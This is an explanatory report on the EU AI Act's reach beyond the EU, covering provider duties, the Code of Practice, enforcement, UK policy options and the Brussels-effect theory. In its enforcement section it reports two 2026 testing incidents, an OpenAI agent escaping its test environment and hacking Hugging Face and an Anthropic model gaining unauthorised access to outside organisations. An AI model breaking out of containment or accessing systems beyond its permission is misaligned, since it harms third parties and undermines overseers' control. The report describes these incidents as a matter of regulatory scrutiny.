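# The global reach of the EU AI Act and national choices on regulating frontier AI

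## The EU AI Act and the choice it leaves to other countries

The EU AI Act is a regulation that governs how companies may sell and use artificial intelligence in the European Union's 27 member states. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since then. Part of it covers the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the law, attributed the most capable of these models to "a handful of companies". Most of those companies are based in the United States or China, and they offer much the same models in London, Toronto and Tokyo as in Paris.

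Every government outside the EU therefore has to decide whether it needs its own law if the same few companies supply nearly every country and the EU already regulates them. A government might hope that the safety work companies do to comply with EU rules will also protect its own people at no extra cost. Sceptics might answer that EU officials work for Europeans, and that a country without its own powers has to accept whatever the companies choose to give it.

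The United Kingdom is still debating whether and how to regulate frontier AI. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, and most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside its jurisdiction.

### Models, providers and the frontier

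Companies can build a general-purpose AI model into many different products. The Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon meets this definition because it can draft a contract, write software and summarise a medical paper, while a program that only reads number plates does not. The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is closer to the finished product. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on Gemini has made a system from Google's model.

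A provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name, whether or not customers pay. Google is the provider of Gemini, and the bank may be the provider of its assistant. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital with a tool for reading X-rays. Most of a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. This depends on where the company supplies the model, so a company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Spain has placed it on the EU market.

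The Act imposes extra safety duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This relative test is hard to apply on its own, so the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion additions, multiplications and similar calculations. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

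Frontier AI is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and British and American officials use it more than European ones do. It overlaps heavily with the Act's category of models with systemic risk, but the two can differ because the frontier moves with every release, while the Act's threshold stays the same until the Commission revises it. A model that crossed the threshold in 2024 is still above it in 2026, even if a dozen better models have come out since.

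A government's options also depend on whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can cut off a customer or fix a fault for everybody at once, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models this way, and that such models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. They can spread through a country's economy without the developer signing a contract there.

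### Three routes out of the EU

EU rules can matter outside the EU when the law itself applies there, when companies choose to follow the rules everywhere, or when other legislatures copy them. Phone chargers are an everyday example of each.

The simplest form of reach is legal. EU law requires new phones sold in the EU to charge through a USB-C port, wherever the manufacturer has its factory or head office. A Korean company that sells phones in Paris has to comply for those phones. Similarly, Article 2 of the AI Act applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or elsewhere. An American developer that does so has to comply with the Act even without an American law requiring it.

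A company can also go beyond the law by applying an EU rule in every market. Apple sold the iPhone 15 with a USB-C port worldwide from September 2023, although the EU requirement covered only phones for the EU and did not take effect until the end of 2024. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this pattern, in which market forces spread EU standards abroad, and other writers now call it the de facto Brussels effect. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that runs a safety test because EU law requires it, then releases the model that passed in Britain and Brazil too.

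In the de jure Brussels effect, legislatures or governments outside the EU adopt rules modelled on EU law. Saudi Arabia, for example, has had its own USB-C requirement for phones since January 2025. A Saudi authority enforces it, and it would remain in force if the EU repealed its rule. The best-known case is the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), large parts of which other legislatures have copied.

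In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf complained that people use "Brussels effect" loosely for any of these routes, and counted four instead of three. In the extra, international route, the EU gets its standards into a treaty or technical standard, which countries then write into their own rules. Since this also ends in national rules, it can be grouped with copying. Greenleaf also uses "de jure" more broadly than most, for legal reach as well as copying.

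Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. A company in California that sells AI in Germany has obligations under the Act, as the article later explains, although it opens by describing these companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. Some of the 47% must therefore be citing the Act because it applies to them and not by free choice, but the figure does not show how many.

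Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those mentioned the Act. Roughly 100 of the nearly 3,000 companies were outside the EU and cited it. Citing the Act in a disclosure also does not show that a company applies it to its products.

### Four choices inside "statutory or principles-based"

Regulation can be both statutory and principles-based, though debates about national AI law often treat the two as alternatives. A duty is statutory if it comes from a legislature, or from someone the legislature empowered to create it, and the law can enforce it. It is principles-based if its wording states the outcome to reach and leaves the method to the company. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is both. It requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", mostly leaves them to work out how, and backs the duty with criminal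 penalties.

The phrase in fact runs together four choices, and a government can make each of them separately.

A country can make a duty binding or leave it voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, described weeks of work with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. With a statutory power of access, the government could have demanded the models.

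A country can write detailed rules or broad principles. A rule might require a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days, while a principle would require it to handle incidents responsibly. Detailed rules can also be voluntary. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. The code is long and specific, but no company has to sign it.

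A country outside the EU can pass one general AI law or leave AI to the regulators that already supervise sectors such as medicine, finance and communications. Under the second approach, the medicines regulator would oversee an AI tool that reads scans, and the financial regulator would oversee one that approves loans.

A country can also put the duties on the companies that develop AI or on the people and organisations that use it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended considering both. Its list of possible approaches includes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. The proposed duty on developers would be another example of a law that is both statutory and principles-based.

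The table places four jurisdictions on these scales. California's entry covers only its 2025 law on frontier developers, and Japan's covers its AI promotion law of the same year.

| | Binding or voluntary? | Detailed rules or broad principles? | One general law or sector regulators? | Duties on developers or users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding, with fines | Mixed: legal duties, with detail in a voluntary code | One general law | Both |
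| UK | Voluntary for frontier developers; existing law binds within each sector | Broad principles | Sector regulators | Mostly users, and developers of products in regulated sectors |
| California | Binding, with fines | Mixed: developers write their own safety plans, but reporting deadlines are fixed | One law, for frontier AI only | Developers |
| Japan | Largely voluntary: a statute without penalties | Broad principles | One framework law, alongside existing sector laws | Both, lightly |

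Some of these table entries are heavily simplified. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the EU splits supervision between the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which handle most other uses of AI. So even the EU AI Act, the standard example of a single general law, relies on many regulators.

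California's law requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from their models. The law leaves much of the plan's content to the developer. Japan, by contrast, passed a statute that expects companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalty for those that do not. Although Japan has an AI statute, as the EU does, what it requires of developers is closer to what the UK requires.

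The UK row describes a position that may be changing. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended oversight by sector and rejected mandatory outside testing of models before release. But in October the same government had tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

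Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith said the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith was criticising the amendment and may have interpreted it as broadly as possible. Even interpreted more narrowly, the amendment would give Britain some binding power over developers, though through a cyber security law rather than an AI law.

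### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **March 2023.** The British government publishes a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asks existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI and proposes no new AI statute for the time being.
- **August 2024.** The EU AI Act comes into force, with most of its duties still to start.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had set out whom they cover.
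- **7 May 2026.** EU institutions agree to postpone the Act's rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. The agreement became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By then the duties on general-purpose models had already applied for nine months.
- **19 October 2026.** The British government tables its AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.
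- **18 November 2026.** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publishes its report, which lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of statutory powers to obtain models for testing or to halt their deployment.
- **30 November 2026.** Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced.
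- **6 December 2026.** Reynolds says that domestic legislation cannot put the brakes on the most advanced AI. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted the business secretary as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

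## What the Act requires and whom it binds

Most of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or reading medical scans. One fairly short chapter puts duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. Some of these duties cover every general-purpose model on the EU market, while others cover only models with systemic risk.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

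Article 53 contains four main duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives their wording as of July 2026.

The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. This must include, among other things, the number of parameters and the computing power and energy used in training. The documentation is not public, but the AI Office and national regulators can request it.

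The provider must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build its model into their own products. A start-up that turns the model into a legal assistant has to comply with the Act for its own product, but it did not train the model and cannot inspect how it works. The provider must therefore give the start-up enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, though the provider may protect its trade secrets.

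The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy lawfully accessible text and images for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Providers must detect and respect these opt-outs. According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide courts but create no duties), the requirement applies wherever the training took place. A company that trained its model in Texas, where US law might have allowed the copying, still needs a policy that meets EU law if it sells the model in Spain.

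Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. It is the only one of the four documents that the public is entitled to see, and people outside the EU can read it too.

Providers of open-weight models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the documents for other developers if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. A model that is free to download does not qualify if, for instance, its licence forbids commercial use. Models with systemic risk are also excluded from the exemption.

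### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training stayed below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, allows it to do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

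This power matters because the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training, so a 2026 model could be more dangerous than a 2024 model trained with twice the computation. The threshold can also cover models that do not pose systemic risks, and a provider whose model crosses it can try to persuade the Commission that its model is one of them.

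Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously or help with something harmful.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
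- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against attack. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

The provider decides whether its model is safe enough, and the AI Office can challenge that decision. The Act does not set a pass mark for these requirements, and no official has to approve a model before its release.

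The duty to reduce risk is also limited to risks "at Union level". If a provider found that its model could disrupt a payment system that only British banks use, Article 55 would probably not require it to do anything. The limit may make little difference for the dangers that worry governments most. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Europeans wherever that person lives, so its provider has to reduce the risk, and other countries may benefit.

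### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 takes up less than a page and may leave a company unsure what an adequate evaluation looks like. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives detailed guidance on such questions, in three chapters covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes most of the Code's commitments one by one.

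The first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form, keep it for at least ten years and normally answer within 14 days any requests from companies that build on the model. When they collect training data from the web, they must not bypass paywalls and must obey robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated visitors what they may copy. They also name a contact for copyright holders' complaints.

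The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory must write a safety framework that defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached. For biological weapons, a tier might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen.

The company then identifies the risks of the particular model, tests it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. It compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and assess it again.

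Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before release. After release, they monitor the model's behavior and give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including to versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity, and a company has two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure.

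The Code is therefore strict about procedure, but it leaves the central judgement to the developer. Two companies could test equally capable models, set different tiers, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them, and both might be following the Code.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

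A company that signs a code of practice can still breach the AI Act. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, gets a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must then assume that the company complies with whatever the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, states in a recital that codes of practice carry no such presumption and have "limited legal effect".

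### Article 2, step by step

Article 2 determines whom the Act covers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the article's current text and the definitions it depends on.

The Act applies to providers that have placed a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge, so a chatbot without a subscription fee counts.

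For AI systems, the Act also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt pays a company in Bangalore to score loan applicants with AI. The system stays in India, but the bank uses the scores in Germany to decide who gets a loan. Without the output rule, European companies could avoid the Act by sending such work abroad.

The rule's reach is uncertain because Article 2 covers output that "is used" in the EU, whereas the related recital refers to output that the company intends for use there. The recital's wording would favor a company that does not know where its customers send its output. The rule covers only systems, so Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not become subject to the general-purpose duties merely because someone in Toronto emails a Claude-written report to Madrid.

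A model provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's questions, and must end the mandate if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. This gives regulators someone under the jurisdiction of European courts. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative.

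The Act exempts AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, such as a university's model for studying proteins. A broader exemption covers any research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

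Article 2 also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules. This exemption covers only systems, although people sometimes take it to cover open-source AI in general. Open-weight models get only the partial relief in Article 53.

### Four cases

Suppose a British company builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it to French shops to answer their customers' questions. Anthropic has placed the model on the EU market, so it has the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The British company has placed a system on the EU market and has much lighter duties, mainly to make sure that customers know they are talking to an AI. If it had built a tool for screening job applicants, it would face the Act's high-risk rules from December 2027.

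The company can ask Anthropic for the documents that Article 53 provides for. If it also wants to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on its own data, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this would make it the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training, which for a frontier model is far more than a company of this kind could afford.

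If the Leeds company sells only in Britain, it places nothing on the EU market and normally has no duties under the Act. The exception is the output rule, which could cover the company even without EU customers. For example, a British retailer might use the company's recruitment tool to rank applicants for a shop in Dublin, and the ranking would then affect people in the EU. The recital's reference to intention would help the Leeds company if it knew nothing about the Dublin shop.

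Companies outside the Act's scope also have no rights under it. Article 53 entitles "providers of AI systems" to documents from the model's developer, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU. A company that sells only in Britain therefore probably cannot demand the documents, though Anthropic may well send it the same ones voluntarily.

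A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business, on a public website from which Europeans can download them, counts as placing the model on the EU market. For a small model under a genuinely open licence, the company would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. For a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it would have all the duties, including evaluation, incident reporting and appointing a representative in the EU.

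The developer could instead clearly exclude the EU from its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. A small German software company could therefore be responsible for documenting a model it did not train, which is a good reason to choose a different model.

The law clearly covers this case, but it would be hard to enforce. A Chinese developer may have no office, staff or revenue in Europe, and the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

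**An American developer uses a model only internally.** This is the hardest of the four cases. A developer in California might keep its most capable model for its own research. It would then supply the model to nobody in the EU, so on a plain reading of the definition it would not have placed the model on the market.

According to the European Commission's 2024 questions and answers, a model also counts as on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. There is an exception for models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are unaffected, and the model has no systemic risk. A frontier model has systemic risk, so its developer cannot use the exception.

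The developer may not need it, however. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU, and a system that only staff in California use does not meet that definition. The answer could change if researchers in the developer's Paris office started using the model, or if the model became essential to a product that the developer sells in Europe, for example by screening the answers of its public chatbot. A model that only helps to write research code in California is probably outside the Act, even if it is more dangerous than anything the company sells.

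### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk uses. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
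| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

High-risk systems on the market before the new dates will be exempt from the rules until their providers significantly change the design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay may also make other legislatures less likely to follow the EU's example.

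The Omnibus did not change the wording of the articles on systemic risk, the duties of general-purpose model providers, the Commission's powers over those models, or the fines. It did remove the Commission's power to approve a Code of Practice through a formal legal act. The Commission instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The Omnibus made the law stricter in some respects. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to produce such material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing it. As with the rest of the Act, a provider outside the EU has to comply if it offers the system in the EU.

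The AI Office also became the only supervisor for most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app. It can inspect these companies' premises, order them to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they cooperate. The Leeds company's chatbot would remain under French supervision because it runs on another company's model.

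Inspectors may enter only premises "located in the Union". OpenAI and Google both have offices in Dublin, but the staff who train and test their most advanced models mostly work elsewhere. For work done outside the Union, the AI Office has to rely on what the companies hand over.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models were binding in their first year, but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to fix a problem. In a serious case, it can restrict the model in the EU or require the provider to withdraw it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

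The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a company cannot reduce its exposure by selling less in Europe unless it leaves altogether.

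The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers began with two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

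Both also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not publicly name the companies. She said the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

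The Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

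Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Both happened during testing, and Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The companies could argue that this exemption applies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could respond that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use, and that word would have little effect if all development were exempt. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so either company's position would be much weaker if it was testing a model that it already sold in Europe. The Commission might also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but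 this is less promising. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to attack real organisations.

The Code of Practice does not resolve the dispute either. Its signatories promise to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable, which covers the period before release, but a voluntary promise cannot extend a law to activities that the law exempts. If the Commission imposed a fine, the Court of Justice would probably have to decide how much of a developer's internal testing the Act covers.

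## Why a company might apply EU rules worldwide

The AI Act requires OpenAI and Anthropic to assess the risks of the models they sell in the EU, but they have no obligation under the Act to give customers in Britain or Brazil the same protection, so whether they do is mostly a business decision.

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) proposed a theory of when market forces alone spread EU rules abroad. Bradford's *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) summarised the theory's five conditions. The regulator needs a large consumer market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, and companies must find it impractical to treat one market differently from the rest. Bradford described the conditions as cumulative, meaning that all five must be met.

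### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier AI

**Market size.** A company will accept a strict rule if the market is large enough to justify complying. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated the EU's share of the world AI market in three ways in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed attempt to apply the theory to AI. Europe accounted for about 20% of AI spending in 2021, and the EU accounted for about 22% of the software market and 15% of world GDP. They concluded that the EU's share of the AI market was probably at least 15%.

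These figures predate ChatGPT and do not show what frontier developers earn in Europe today. A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, put EU spending on American technology of all kinds at €264 billion a year, and few American companies would readily give up their share.

For EU rules to spread, the same companies must also sell both inside and outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung contrasted EU rules on chemicals, which spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, with rules on metals, which did not because most metal companies sell within one region. Frontier AI companies are much more like chemical companies in this respect.

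**Regulatory capacity.** Companies have little reason to follow a rule abroad if they can ignore it in Europe. Enforcement of the GDPR has been mixed. By the end of 2021 regulators had issued 990 fines and other penalties, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But the Irish regulator, which handles many of the largest technology companies, had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved, according to an Irish Council for Civil Liberties report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite.

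The AI Act avoids that bottleneck by giving the AI Office responsibility for general-purpose models. But the office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it faces political pressure from outside. Galloway and Echikson reported in *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* that American officials had threatened retaliation against European regulators who crack down on US companies. The LessWrong post added that three American companies hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market, and argued that Europeans will struggle to discipline suppliers they depend on. The EU has the legal powers it needs but has not yet shown that it will use them against a frontier developer.

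**Strict standards.** EU rules can change what companies do in another jurisdiction only if they are stricter than the local rules in at least some respects. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU, and at the federal level it has not. But individual states have become rivals to the EU in setting strict standards. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggested that California, New York and Illinois could shape American policy, because frontier developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

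California also requires safety frameworks, so the EU's requirement adds less to a company's obligations than it would have in 2022. The EU still requires more on copyright and on officials' access to models.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) described a more demanding version of this condition, in which EU rules must be strict enough that following them also satisfies other countries' rules. They doubted that the Act fully meets it, because the Act borrows its methods from product safety law and protects fundamental rights poorly, so a company might need extra measures in a country with stronger rights law. They still expected the Act to have some Brussels effect.

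Bradford describes consumer markets as inelastic targets of regulation because consumers, unlike capital, generally cannot leave a jurisdiction. A hedge fund may move its trading to avoid a rule on derivatives, but a teacher in France will not move abroad to use a better chatbot. Developers cannot escape the rules by moving their headquarters either.

Siegmann and Anderljung identified two weaker points in this argument. They noted that some business customers could move work out of the EU, but thought this would usually cost more than compliance. Suppliers could also launch new products elsewhere first, leaving customers in Europe to wait.

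Bradford said **non-divisibility**, the difficulty of following different rules in different markets, is the most important condition in the theory because it explains why a company follows some EU rules everywhere and others only in Europe. The difficulty can be legal. When the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies could not merge only in the United States, even though American authorities had approved the deal. The difficulty can also be technical, as when a company has built privacy protections deep into a product, or economic, when making two versions is possible but wasteful. Some companies also keep a single version because customers elsewhere would resent getting a worse one.

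No law prevents a developer from selling one model in Europe and another in America, so any non-divisibility in frontier AI must be technical, economic or reputational. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, considered these obstacles weak and called AI applications "far from non-divisible" because providers can easily adapt them to different markets. This objection is a serious problem for the theory, but it applies much better to some of the Act's duties than to others.

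### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung published their analysis in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. The draft Act they studied mainly covered high-risk uses of AI, such as medical devices and hiring, and the Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

Siegmann and Anderljung's main addition to Bradford's theory was to ask how early in development a rule forces a company to split its product. A developer collects data, trains a model, adjusts it, tests it and builds an interface. If a rule requires different training data, the company needs two models and has to do every later step twice. Siegmann and Anderljung called this "early forking" and expected companies to avoid it by selling one product everywhere. If the rule affects only the interface, two versions cost little more than one. Tesla, for instance,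 used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe after driver-assistance rules changed there, and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

They thought companies were particularly likely to apply EU rules to medical devices sold abroad. Manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide, and changing it for one market could mean repeating expensive safety studies. They were less sure about software for hiring and managing workers. They expected little effect outside the EU in credit scoring, policing and border control, where suppliers are mostly national or regional.

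Among the draft's requirements for high-risk systems, they expected companies to be most likely to apply those on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity worldwide. Companies might apply the data requirements either worldwide or only in the EU. Using different training data for the EU would mean splitting the product into separate versions early in development, which favours keeping a single product. But the draft also required data to suit the place where the customer would use the system, and regulators could have read that as requiring a separate European model.

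Siegmann and Anderljung also described how EU rules could indirectly affect products elsewhere. If a risk assessment done for the EU uncovers a fault, an American court may later ask why the company did nothing about it in the United States, which gives the company a good reason to fix the fault everywhere. More speculatively, they added that some companies might respond by making their European products different enough that findings about them would not apply elsewhere.

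For general-purpose models, which they called foundation models, they rated a de facto effect "likely for some". The effect depended on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final law covered such models, and whether compliance required changes to training. The final Act covers them, but with duties that did not exist when they wrote. The high-risk rules they assessed will not apply until December 2027. Their method is therefore more useful than their forecasts, which are hard to check at present.

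### The decision in four quantities

Their method compares what a company would earn outside the EU with one version and with two. A simplified form also covers the decision to stay in the EU at all. It needs four quantities, measured over the same period:

- **R** is the company's profit from the EU before it pays anything to comply with the rule.
- **K** is the fixed cost of complying, such as designing a new test.
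- **c** is the cost of extending the rule to other markets, including any sales lost there because the product has become slower, dearer or less capable.
- **d** is the cost of keeping two versions, such as a second training run, duplicate maintenance and checks on where each customer is.

A company that stays in the EU has to pay K. It must then either extend the rule or keep two versions, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. So it serves the EU if

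R > K + min(c, d)

and, if it stays, it applies the rule worldwide if

c < d.

The cases below are invented illustrations, in millions of euros, and do not estimate any real company's costs.

| Case | R | K | d | c | Cheapest way to comply | Profit left from the EU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is cheap to extend | 900 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 40 + 15 = 55 | 845 | Stay, and apply the rule worldwide |
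| Rule is costly to extend | 900 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 800 | Stay, with separate versions |
| EU profit is small | 30 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 40 + 15 = 55 | −25 | Withdraw from the EU |

When the rule is cheap to extend, maintaining separate versions would cost the company 45 million more than maintaining one. If the cost of extending it, c, rises to 200 million, perhaps because the rule makes the product noticeably worse and American customers switch to a rival, the company complies only in Europe and people elsewhere do not benefit from the rule. In the last case, the company's EU profit does not cover the fixed cost.

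R and K do not appear in the second condition. A profitable European market gives a company a reason to stay, but raising R from 900 to 9,000 would not by itself make it extend the rule to anyone outside the EU. The size of the EU market therefore does not prove that its rules will spread, because a company that stays must still decide whether to apply them elsewhere.

Extending a rule can also earn a company more than it costs. Crum argued that AI companies cannot create enough trust in their products by themselves, and so benefit from regulation that gives customers a reason to trust those products. If a hospital in Toronto prefers a model that meets EU requirements, the developer gains by offering it there, even if a separate Canadian version would cost almost nothing.

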